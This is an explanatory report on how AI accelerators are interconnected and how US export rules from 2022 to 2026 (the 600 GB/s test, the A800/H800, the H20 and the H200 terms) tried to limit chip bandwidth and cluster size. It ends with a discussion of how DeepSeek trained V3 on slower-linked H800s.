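# Cluster-Size and Bandwidth Limits on Governed AI Chips, and Rewiring as a Way Around Them

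## How AI chips are connected, and why limiting the connections limits training

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the matrix multiplications that make up most of a neural network's work. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. No single accelerator is fast enough to train a leading AI model, so developers join many of them into a cluster and divide the work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a frontier developer using more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The chips exchange intermediate results throughout training over links, adapters and switches, which together are called the interconnect.

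Governments that want to restrict who can train such models have mostly restricted the sale of fast chips. Some rules and proposals restrict a chip's connections rather than its speed, by limiting how much data it may exchange with other chips per second (its interconnect bandwidth) or how many other chips it may exchange data with. In this report, a governed chip is an accelerator whose sale, use or connections are restricted. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) presents limits on connections as a more targeted tool than denying people chips, because small groups of chips would still work as before. It also calls technical enforcement of this sort "highly speculative".

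A rule that lets someone own powerful chips but not connect many of them is hard to enforce, because the chips are in the owner's building, out of the regulator's sight, and the owner can buy more cables. Either some part of the hardware has to block the extra connections, or somebody has to be able to find them. Which part could block them depends on the routes by which data leaves a chip.

### From the chip to the cable

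Nvidia's current Rubin GPU is a good example. Nvidia sells it mainly in a rack of 72, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which contains every layer of interconnect that matters here.

The data closest to a GPU's processor sits in the GPU's own memory, which consists of stacks of chips in the same package. Each Nvidia Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes (GB) of this memory, with a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s). Every route out of the package is much slower.

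The fastest connection out of a Rubin GPU is NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between GPUs, which runs at 3 TB/s per GPU, counting both directions. NVLink has its own switches inside the rack, so any of the 72 GPUs can reach any other. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the wiring is copper. A group of chips joined by the fastest links is called a high-bandwidth domain. Rubin's predecessor, Blackwell, also came in domains of up to 72 GPUs, with 1.8 TB/s per GPU counting both directions, according to Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack Scale AI Architecture*. Many articles from earlier in 2026 give Rubin's NVLink speed as 3.6 TB/s. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reported in November that Nvidia had cut that figure by a sixth and also lowered the memory bandwidth figure from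 22 TB/s, but had left the computing speed unchanged. A manufacturer can therefore change a chip's link speed without changing its computing speed, as a limit on bandwidth alone would require.

Accelerators generally also have a PCIe connection, the general-purpose bus that joins a computer's main processor to its other parts. ServeTheHome reports that Rubin has a fifth-generation PCIe interface with sixteen lanes, which amounts to about 64 GB/s in each direction. Rubin's main path to its host processor is a faster proprietary link, at 1.8 TB/s both ways for each pair of GPUs. PCIe is slow by comparison, but data can still leave the chip through it. A rule that restricts NVLink but not PCIe therefore works only if nobody will accept the loss of speed, and O'Gara and colleagues count this among the weak points of connection limits.

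The data-centre network connects GPUs in different racks. A network adapter turns the GPU's data into packets, switches route the packets, and cables carry them, usually copper over a few metres and optical fibre over longer distances. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists the adapter bandwidth as 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) per GPU. A current top-end Ethernet switch, Nvidia's Spectrum-6, handles 102.4 Tb/s, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*. One such switch can serve 64 GPUs at full rate, fewer than one rack holds, so a large cluster needs many switches in several tiers. Several companies make this equipment, and much of it is also used in data centres unrelated to AI.

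These numbers are easy to misread because they follow different conventions. Network engineers count in bits and chip designers in bytes, and a byte is eight bits, so 1.6 Tb/s is 0.2 TB/s. Network figures also normally count one direction, whereas Nvidia's NVLink figures add the two directions together. In one direction, NVLink carries 1,500 GB/s, 7.5 times the adapter's 200 GB/s, but someone who reads "3" TB/s for NVLink and "1.6" Tb/s for the adapter might think NVLink is only about twice as fast. Nvidia's network figure for Rubin, 0.45 TB/s per GPU, also counts both directions. The adapters account for 0.4 TB/s of that, and the remaining 0.05 is probably each GPU's share of a separate network processor that serves four GPUs. A legal threshold that doesn't specify bits or bytes, and one direction or two, could be off by a factor of 16.

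| Route out of a Rubin GPU | What it reaches | Usual published figure | One way |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | the other 71 GPUs in the rack | 3 TB/s, both ways | 1,500 GB/s |
| Network adapters | other racks | 1.6 Tb/s, one way | 200 GB/s |
| PCIe, fifth generation, 16 lanes | host processor and other devices | 64 GB/s, one way | 64 GB/s |

### Dividing a training run

How much these speeds matter depends on what the chips have to send each other, which depends on how the engineers split up the work. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the real text, compute how to change each parameter to reduce the error (the gradient), and update the parameters.

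In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works on a different share of the batch. The copies must stay identical, so before each update the chips add up their gradients and all receive the total, an operation called an all-reduce.

The standard way to do it is to arrange the N chips in a ring and cut the gradients into N chunks. Each chip passes one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own version of the chunk and passes the sum on. After N−1 such steps every chip holds one chunk that is complete, the sum over all N. Another N−1 steps pass the finished chunks round the ring until everybody has all of them. *Ring tree algorithms* works through the case of four chips, which takes six steps. Each step moves 1/N of the data, so every chip sends

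2(N−1)/N × the size of the data.

Nvidia's benchmark code uses the same factor, as an exchange on the company's developer forum, *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?*, shows.

When eight chips train a model with 70 billion parameters, the gradients come to 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. The factor for eight chips is 2 × 7/8, or 1.75, so each chip sends 245 GB. Ignoring the small delay at the start of each transfer, this takes about 0.8 seconds over links that carry 300 GB/s one way and about 1.2 seconds over links that carry 200 GB/s. The slower speed is the one-way NVLink speed of the A800 and H800, the chips that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market. Four years later, a Rubin GPU gets the same speed between racks from its ordinary network adapters.

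Whether an extra 0.4 seconds matters depends on how long the chips spend calculating between exchanges. Suppose each step covers four million tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the step needs about 1.7 × 10^18 operations. Sastry and colleagues put the H100's peak at 990 trillion operations per second and assume that a real run achieves 30 per cent of it. Eight H100s would then need twelve minutes for the step, which makes 0.4 seconds negligible. Two thousand H100s would need only 2.8 seconds. Each chip does less of the calculation in the larger cluster, but the amount of data it must exchange rises slightly, towards twice the size of the gradients. The exchange now takes 0.9 seconds at 300 GB/s or 1.4 seconds at 200, so the slower links make the whole step about an eighth longer.

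A limit on connections restricts large training runs in particular, mainly because adding chips divides the arithmetic but leaves the communication per chip roughly constant, so a bigger cluster spends a larger share of its time communicating. The calculation above overstates the penalty. An H100 could not hold a model of this size, so engineers would spread each copy over several chips, each of which exchanges gradients only for its own part. Good software also starts sending the first gradients while the chip is still computing the last. A common variant, sharded data parallelism, saves memory but not traffic. It stores a slice of the model on each chip and gathers the missing slices just before the chip needs them, as AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* describes.

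Pipeline parallelism splits the model into consecutive blocks of layers and places each block on a different chip or group of chips, which passes its results to the next. Meta's Llama 2 70B, for example, has 80 layers and represents each token with 8,192 numbers in each layer. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, one group would send the next 67 megabytes on the forward pass and receive the same amount on the backward pass. Each transfer would take a third of a millisecond over a Rubin GPU's network adapters. Pipelining's main drawback is idle time, because the later groups have nothing to do until the first results reach them, but it tolerates slow links between chips well.

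Tensor parallelism is much less tolerant of slow connections. It splits each layer over several chips, each of which computes part of every multiplication. In the usual design, the chips combine their partial results in an operation called an all-reduce four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 320 all-reduces of 67 megabytes for the same passage of 4,096 tokens, and each of eight chips sends about 38 GB in total. On the assumptions above, eight H100s would take 0.72 seconds to do the arithmetic. The exchanges would add 0.13 seconds at 300 GB/s one way, 0.19 seconds at 200 GB/s, and 0.59 seconds at the 64 GB/s of PCIe. Larger batches do not help, because the traffic grows with every token. Software also has trouble overlapping the exchanges with computation, because the next multiplication needs the combined result.

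Engineers therefore match the type of parallelism to the layer of interconnect. Tensor parallelism stays inside the high-bandwidth domain, and pipeline and data parallelism run across the data-centre network. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes the same division for Nvidia's current rack. NVLink is used for splitting a model and for the all-to-all exchanges in models built from many specialised sub-networks, while network adapters handle traffic between racks.

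A rule's effect therefore depends on which layer of connections it limits. Slower NVLink slows tensor parallelism, but the chips' owner can use less of it, losing some efficiency, and still build a cluster of any size. A tight limit on traffic leaving a group of chips restricts the gradient exchange that lets many groups train one model. The limit has to be very tight because pipeline parallelism needs so little bandwidth. These estimates assume standard training methods, and they would change considerably with low-communication training, in which groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form.

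### What a rule can limit

Connection rules differ in the quantity they restrict, and the quantity largely settles who or what can enforce them.

A rule can limit the speed of a chip's links, and the A800 and H800 are the main examples. The manufacturer builds the limit into the chip, so if the owner cannot restore the missing speed, nobody has to inspect the chips after the sale. But a speed limit does not restrict how many chips an owner can connect, so a cluster of ten thousand slowed chips still complies.

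A rule can also limit the number or identity of a chip's peers, the other chips with which it may exchange data. Sastry and colleagues describe a version in which chips in a pre-authorised group, called a pod, communicate at full speed with each other but hardly at all with anything outside. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish a fixed set, a pod whose membership the owner cannot change after manufacture or installation, from an adjustable cap, which an authorised body can raise or lower after the sale. One fixed-set proposal would seal pods of up to 256 chips. With either approach, the links inside the group can be as fast as the designer likes, which suits someone who wants to run models or train small ones. However, the hardware must be able to identify what it is connected to.

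The usual solution is attestation. The device has a pair of cryptographic keys. The secret key stays in a protected circuit called the root of trust, and the manufacturer or a regulator keeps a record of the public key. When a verifier asks the device to identify itself, the device takes measurements, typically a digital fingerprint of the firmware it is running, and signs them with the secret key. The verifier checks the signature against the public key and the fingerprint against a list of approved firmware. The request usually includes a fresh random number so that an old response can't be reused. The proof is reliable as long as nobody has extracted the secret key or tampered with the circuit that takes the measurements.

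Passing the test also establishes only the GPU's own identity and firmware, and nothing about the adapter, switch or cable attached to it. Parts that cannot sign their own statements are unattested components, and anyone relying on the limit has to assume they are what they appear to be. Even a chain of genuine devices does not provide a map of the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a server's host processor can detect the connections in its own server but may have no information about the wider layout, and that network adapters and switches receive information only about their immediate neighbours.

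The last quantity a rule can limit is the total computing power of the connected chips. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used this quantity to decide which clusters had to be reported. According to Sastry and colleagues' summary, the requirement covered clusters of more than 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, with chips connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. The link speed only helped to decide which chips counted as connected. A Rubin GPU's network adapters run at sixteen times that 100-gigabit threshold.

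As chips get faster, fewer of them can reach the same total computing power, so a fixed limit on the number of chips allows more powerful clusters. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, but 25,000 Rubin GPUs at the 4,000 trillion operations per second that Nvidia gives for them. A rule that counts chips treats a pod of 256 Rubin GPUs the same as a pod of 256 H100s, although the Rubin pod has about four times the computing power. A limit on total computing power is better in principle, since the total is closest to what regulators worry about, but it is also the hardest to enforce in hardware, because no single chip, adapter or switch can measure the total. The regulator has to rely on the owner's declaration, or on inspectors who can work out the effective cluster, meaning all the chips that can usefully work on one training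 run, whatever configuration the owner declared.

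## The 600 GB/s export threshold and the A800 and H800 chips

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a numerical limit on how fast an AI chip bound for China could exchange data with other chips. The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence and lists them by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The rule added ECCN 3A090 for advanced chips. Shipping a 3A090 chip to China required a licence, and the Bureau's stated policy was to refuse most applications.

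### Two conditions, both necessary

A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two conditions. The first was that it could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, adding up both directions and all of its inputs and outputs. Connections to volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, did not count.

The second condition was a processing score of at least 4,800. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which put operations of different bit lengths on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations.

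Officials almost certainly had in mind Nvidia's A100, the company's main data-centre GPU from 2020 until the H100 replaced it. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its NVLink connections carry exactly 600 GB/s, counting both directions.

The entry covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by designing a chip that failed either one. Cutting the transfer rate did not reduce processing speed, which is what customers mainly pay for.

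The 2022 test was aimed at chips that are both fast and easy to combine. Requiring both had the practical merit of sparing gaming cards. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a performance score of nearly 5,300, higher than the A100's. But it has no NVLink, so it is poorly suited to tensor parallelism, and its PCIe connection provides only 64 GB/s counting both directions, far below the 600 GB/s threshold.

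The rule still applied to each chip individually, and an ordinary Chinese buyer could purchase any number of chips that fell just under either threshold. Those chips came under a less restrictive entry, 3A991, which covers anything with a transfer rate of 150 GB/s or more and applies only to a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea.

### "Have or are programmable to have"

The entry covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the 600 GB/s rate. The words "programmable to have" matter for every kind of connection limit because a manufacturer can slow a chip's links in two ways. It can permanently disable some of the circuits, or it can leave them intact and limit their speed through firmware, the built-in software that operates the device. If a chip's firmware limited it to, say, 400 GB/s but an update could restore it to 600, the entry still covered it.

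Neither the entry nor its technical notes define "programmable". The entry doesn't specify who does the programming, so it probably also covered a chip that only the manufacturer could unlock, with a secret key. This is a problem for anyone who favours adjustable caps. Such caps are designed so that somebody can lift them, so on this reading they would not have taken a chip out of 3A090.

The Bureau's technical notes defined a chip's transfer rate as the highest value its manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. An exporter could classify a chip from its data sheet, and no one had to measure the rate. A chip listed at 400 GB/s needed a licence if its firmware could restore 600, but an official would have had to know about the firmware to object.

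When Reuters reported on the A800 in November 2022, an Nvidia spokesperson said that the chip met the government's test and could not be programmed to exceed it. In that statement, Nvidia did not explain how it had enforced the limit. Chip makers routinely disable parts of a chip after manufacture by blowing microscopic fuses, which also lets them sell partly defective chips as cheaper models. If Nvidia limited the A800's links this way, the limit holds as long as the firmware cannot override the fuses, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on Nvidia's assurance that it cannot.

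### How Nvidia met the test

NVLink is a bundle of separate links. The A100 has twelve, each carrying 50 GB/s counting both directions, and the A800 has eight, for a total of 400 GB/s. The two chips have the same arithmetic speed and memory.

The rule counted all inputs and outputs, so it included PCIe as well as NVLink. PCIe adds 64 GB/s on these chips, for a total of 664 GB/s on the A100 and 464 GB/s on the A800. With eleven NVLink links, the A800 would have totaled 614 GB/s and still been subject to the rule. Ten links would have brought it down to 564 GB/s, so Nvidia removed two more than the threshold required.

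The H800, the Chinese version of the H100, followed in March 2023, and for some time nobody outside Nvidia could be sure how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Reuters quoted a source in the Chinese chip industry who put its transfer rate at about half the H100's, which would be 450 GB/s counting both directions. Nvidia said only that its 800-series products complied with the export rules. Later technical papers gave figures of 400, 200 and 160 GB/s.

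The best public source on the H800's NVLink bandwidth is a 2025 paper by engineers at DeepSeek, who had run a large cluster of these chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that Nvidia cut the bandwidth from 900 GB/s to 400, counting both directions. The lower figures for the same links are 200 GB/s, which counts one direction, and about 160 GB/s, which is how much of that is achievable in practice. The export threshold can't be used to tell whether the true figure is 400 or 450, because the H800's newer PCIe connection adds 128 GB/s and either total is below 600. But 400 is exactly eight links of 50 GB/s, the same as the A800.

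DeepSeek's engineers also mention that the H800 is slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for physics simulations and hardly at all for AI training.

In the previous section's example of tensor parallelism, the H800's missing links make the whole job take about 13 per cent longer than on the H100. The arithmetic takes 0.72 seconds. The exchanges add 0.19 seconds at the H800's 200 GB/s one way, but would add only 0.08 seconds at the H100's 450 GB/s.

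The export limit did not reduce the bandwidth between servers. In a typical H100 server, each GPU has a network adapter that carries 400 gigabits per second one way, or 50 GB/s, which is far below what either chip's NVLink can carry. A server full of H800s could use the same adapters. The limit applied to the high-bandwidth domain, not to the data-centre network, so a buyer could legally use ordinary equipment to make ten thousand H800s work together.

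### Chinese designers and the same threshold

The threshold also affected companies that exported nothing from the United States. When the Bureau added the new entry, it also extended its controls to advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology. Chinese designers who relied on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, therefore had to keep their chips below the same limits or lose their supplier.

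Biren, a Shanghai start-up, had announced its BR100 processor in August 2022, two months before the rule. On paper the BR100 was several times faster than the A100, so only its transfer rate could keep it out of 3A090. In October, Bloomberg reported that TSMC had suspended production for Biren. In November, the *Financial Times* reported that Biren and Alibaba were slowing their designs to comply. It cited Biren's website, where the BR100's listed transfer rate had dropped from 640 GB/s to 576 GB/s.

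Biren's change looks deliberate. The BR100 was designed with eight links of 64 GB/s each, counting both directions, plus a 128 GB/s PCIe connection, for a total of 640 GB/s. Removing one link brings the total to 576 GB/s, below the 600 GB/s threshold. Biren seems to have counted PCIe towards the total and removed as little bandwidth as it could. The evidence for Alibaba is weaker because it comes from unnamed sources rather than a published specification. Even in Biren's case, a new figure on a website doesn't show what changed in the silicon or whether the change could be undone.

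The adjustment did not help Biren for long. In October 2023 the US government added the company to its Entity List, which requires a licence to supply a listed firm, whatever the specifications of its chips.

### The reversal of October 2023

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the test, explaining that some chips outside the original entry could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. The passage does not name the A800 or H800, but they fit the description better than any other product then on sale. In effect, the Bureau had concluded that slower links did little to reduce a fast chip's usefulness for training.

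The new version of 3A090 has no transfer-rate condition. It uses two other measures. Total processing performance, or TPP, is a tidier form of the old processing score:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

Most of what an AI chip does is multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Data sheets normally count each one as two operations, hence the factor of 2. In practice, an exporter can multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length, ignoring the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for data containing many zeros.

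Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. The Bureau explained that it is meant to stop customers from buying a larger number of smaller chips that together would be as powerful as a restricted chip. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called such purchases "chiplet workarounds". If someone divided an H100 into nine equal pieces, each would have a TPP of about 1,760, well under 4,800, but the same density as the whole chip.

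The rule has two tiers. The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers any chip with

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers data-centre chips with

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

For chips in the lower tier, exporters to China could use a lighter procedure: notify the Bureau and wait 25 days for an objection.

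The H800 performs 16-bit arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, about 990 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800. That is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, which is enough to put the chip in the upper tier. It would also qualify on density, because its 814-square-millimetre die gives it a density of about 19.4, against a threshold of 5.92. The A800 also meets both tests, but more narrowly, with a TPP of 4,992 and a density of 6.0.

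The table shows how both versions of 3A090 apply to the server models of Nvidia's chips and to the RTX 4090. The transfer rates are the sum of NVLink and PCIe bandwidth in both directions. The last row is the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule.

| Chip | Transfer rate, GB/s | TPP | Performance density | In 3A090, 2022 test | In 3A090, 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 664 | 4,992 | 6.0 | yes | yes |
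| A800 | 464 | 4,992 | 6.0 | no | yes |
| H100 | 1,028 | 15,800 | 19.4 | yes | yes |
| H800 | 528 | 15,800 | 19.4 | no | yes |
| RTX 4090 | 64 | 5,285 | 8.7 | no | yes |
| H20 | 1,028 | 2,368 | 2.9 | no | no |

The RTX 4090 became subject to the controls because the Bureau had removed the bandwidth condition that kept it outside them. The Bureau softened the change for chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. It exempted those with a TPP under 4,800 and allowed the notification procedure for faster ones.

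The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but Nvidia disclosed in late October that the government had brought the date forward for its data-centre products, including the A800 and H800. By then, the A800 had been sold legally in China for about a year and the H800 for about seven months. The Bureau also used the rule to ask for technical proposals that would stop large numbers of controlled chips from working together.

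One passage in the 2023 document contradicts this. Under Topic 21, a commenter asked the Bureau to explain how to calculate the aggregate bidirectional transfer rate. The Bureau replied that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090" and had rewritten the technical notes to make it clearer.

The text of the regulation settles the matter, because exporters have to comply with the entry and not with the commentary printed before it. The amended 3A090 uses only TPP and performance density, and none of its four new technical notes mentions a transfer rate. Later in the same document, the Bureau says the amendment removes the old paragraph and all its sub-paragraphs. A transfer-rate test remains in the lower entry 3A991, at the old level of 150 GB/s. The reply may have been a loose reference to that entry, but it seems more likely to be left over from a draft in which the parameter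 was still part of 3A090.

### Switches and routers

These controls never covered most of the equipment that joins chips into a cluster. Under Topic 20, another commenter noted that the 2022 definition of an operation was broad enough to include almost any handling of data, and asked how to classify the main chip in a fast switch. Such a switch moves far more than 600 GB/s, so its main chip might meet both conditions if forwarding packets counted as processing.

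The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had not intended the controls to cover telecommunications equipment or components designed for such equipment. Even a router or switch that met the technical limits for a controlled computer would not be covered. However, the Bureau said some of these products might come under a separate part of the list because they contain encryption.

The new formula makes the question less pressing. TPP counts only multiply-accumulate operations, and a switch chip performs few or none. Some switches speed up an all-reduce by adding gradients in transit, but this involves no multiplication.

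The reply was about telecommunications equipment, so it is less clear how it applies to a switch that only connects GPUs, such as Nvidia's NVLink switch. The question matters little if a manufacturer sells the switch inside a rack of controlled GPUs, because a neighbouring entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain 3A090 chips. It matters more for switches that a customer buys separately.

The list does include some interconnect equipment. Entry 4A003.g, which is unconnected with the AI rules, covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external connections faster than 2 GB/s per link in one direction. Any modern network link is faster than that. But the entry exempts passive equipment, which should include plain copper cables, and "network access controllers", which should include ordinary network adapters. It also refers readers to the telecommunications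 part of the list for anything that belongs there. With these exclusions, the entry covers few of the parts needed to connect a large number of GPUs.

### The H20 and the return of interconnect bandwidth

Nvidia designed the H20 around the 2023 thresholds as closely as it had designed the A800 around the old one. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. The first test of the lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400, 32 more than the H20's. The second test requires a density of 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9.

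Since the export rules no longer limited the transfer rate, Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, and faster memory than the H100's. A little over a year after it began selling China chips with reduced link speeds, Nvidia was reducing their arithmetic speed instead. The H20 was weak for training but good at running finished models, which often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed.

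In April 2025 the US government closed this route as well, partly because of the chips' connections. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), officials told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". They cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. Nvidia (2025) reported in its results for the quarter that the requirement cost it $4.5 billion in unsold stock and purchase commitments.

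Interconnect bandwidth was thus a criterion again, but a vaguer one than in 2022, because the threshold was the H20's own bandwidth and no figure was given. Read literally, "or" would cover a chip that matched the H20's links but had poor memory and little computing speed. "Combination thereof" could mean that officials intended to weigh links and memory against each other. The wording comes from Nvidia's summary for its investors, and the original notice may be more precise. That notice went to the company and was not added to the published list, so outsiders could not learn the limit from the regulations.

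Fortune (2025) reported that in July, as part of a trade truce with China, the government signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all.

### The 2026 terms for H200-class chips

President Trump went further in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, JD Supra reported. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its NVLink bandwidth is 900 GB/s, counting both directions, which is more than twice the H800's.

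The Bureau of Industry and Security then set the licensing terms in January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s.

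These terms set no limit on interconnect bandwidth, but the applicant must declare it, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips do not exceed the declared figure. Officials can consider that figure when they decide on a licence. In 2022, by contrast, the Bureau set a threshold but relied on manufacturers' published specifications.

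The 2026 rule also contains the definition the commenter had asked for. It defines interconnect bandwidth as the total transfer rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, counting both directions and including connections "over a system peripheral bus", which means PCIe. The Bureau therefore ended up counting bandwidth the way Biren had. The definition excludes connections between chips in the same package. This matters for recent designs such as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which have two large pieces of silicon joined inside one package by a link much faster than NVLink.

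The 2022 test excluded all traffic to volatile memory, which left it unclear how to treat a link through which one chip reads memory attached to another. Under the new definitions, any memory connection left out of the interconnect figure must be counted in the memory figure, wherever the memory is, so a designer can no longer keep a link out of both figures by calling it a memory connection.

The volume condition in the case-by-case policy would make another H800 pointless. For each chip model, the total processing performance that an exporter ships to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The limit for a chip sold only in China is therefore zero. The 2022 rule, by contrast, had rewarded Nvidia for making a slower version for the Chinese market.

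A US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. By then the chips also needed import licences from the Chinese government. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of the chips that each company had US permission to buy had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 generation in its third quarter, but Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

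### The position in December 2026

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 today depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, not its transfer rate. The Bureau removed the 600 GB/s test in 2023, and the January 2026 rule is good evidence that the test was not later restored. That rule takes its definition of TPP from the technical notes to 3A090, but the Bureau had to define interconnect bandwidth separately, in a different part of the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule on remote access to overseas data centres also sets its threshold in TPP.

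The status of the April 2025 notice about the H20 is harder to establish because the notice was never on the published list. The January terms would not help an exporter of H20s. The chip's TPP and memory bandwidth are well within the limits for case-by-case review, and its fast links would not disqualify it, but it would fail the volume condition because Nvidia made it for the Chinese market.

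## What DeepSeek's H800 cluster showed about slower links

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model on H800s in 2024 and published an unusually detailed account of the work. Its cluster is the best public evidence of how a limit on a chip's bandwidth affects a buyer who complies with it. The H800 was legal when Nvidia put it on sale, and nothing in DeepSeek's papers suggests that anyone tampered with the chips. Its engineers designed the model and wrote software to suit the chips' slower links.

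### The cluster and the training run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a cluster of 2,048 H800s, eight to a server. NVLink joins the GPUs within a server, and InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, joins the servers. The report lists bandwidths of 160 GB/s for NVLink and 50 GB/s for InfiniBand, a ratio of 3.2 to 1. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a ratio of about 4 to 1 for the same cluster. The ratios differ because the first report compares NVLink's speed in practice with the nominal speed of an InfiniBand adapter. The later paper gives both the nominal speed and the speed in practice for each link.

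| Link, GB/s per GPU, one way | H800, nominal | H800, achieved | H100, nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink, inside the server | 200 | 160 | 450 |
| InfiniBand, between servers | 50 | 40 | 50 |

Each server has eight 400-gigabit InfiniBand adapters, as H100 servers typically do, although Zhao and colleagues write that the adapters are there "to compensate" for the slower NVLink. The export threshold did not cover the network between servers, so DeepSeek could buy the same one as an American company.

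DeepSeek trained V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The main stage took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, took 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, so the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours gives its much-quoted cost of $5.576 million, which excludes earlier research and experiments.

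DeepSeek kept its chips reasonably busy, averaging 432 trillion useful operations per second on each, or 44 per cent of the H800's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on H100s with full-speed NVLink. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency because DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most of V3's multiplications, and the H800's 8-bit peak is twice as high. The chips averaged about 22 per cent of that peak. Models of V3's type are also harder to run efficiently, so neither percentage isolates the effect of the slower links.

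### A model designed around two speeds of link

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks eight of them for each token. One further expert processes every token. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues estimate that V3 needs 250 billion operations per token of training, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. This tenfold reduction in computation explains most of V3's low GPU-hour total, so the total is weak evidence about the effect of slower links.

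The mixture-of-experts design requires a lot of communication between GPUs. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and every token's data has to travel to its experts and back. The technical report puts the resulting ratio of computing to communication at about 1 to 1, so GPUs that alternated between the two would have spent about half their time waiting. Choosing this design made DeepSeek more dependent on the network between servers, which the export rule did not restrict.

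DeepSeek reduced this traffic by limiting each token to experts in at most four of the eight servers. A token bound for several experts in one server crosses the InfiniBand network once, and NVLink then passes copies to the right GPUs. If the router picked eight experts at random, a token would reach 5.3 servers on average, so the cap cuts average traffic by at least a quarter and worst-case traffic by half. However, a token sometimes misses an expert that would have suited it better. Zhao and colleagues say they tested this routing for lost accuracy, but the result they give, a loss below 0.25 per cent, is for 8-bit arithmetic.

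The GPUs also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halved the outgoing traffic. The results came back in 16 bits to preserve accuracy, so round-trip traffic fell by a quarter.

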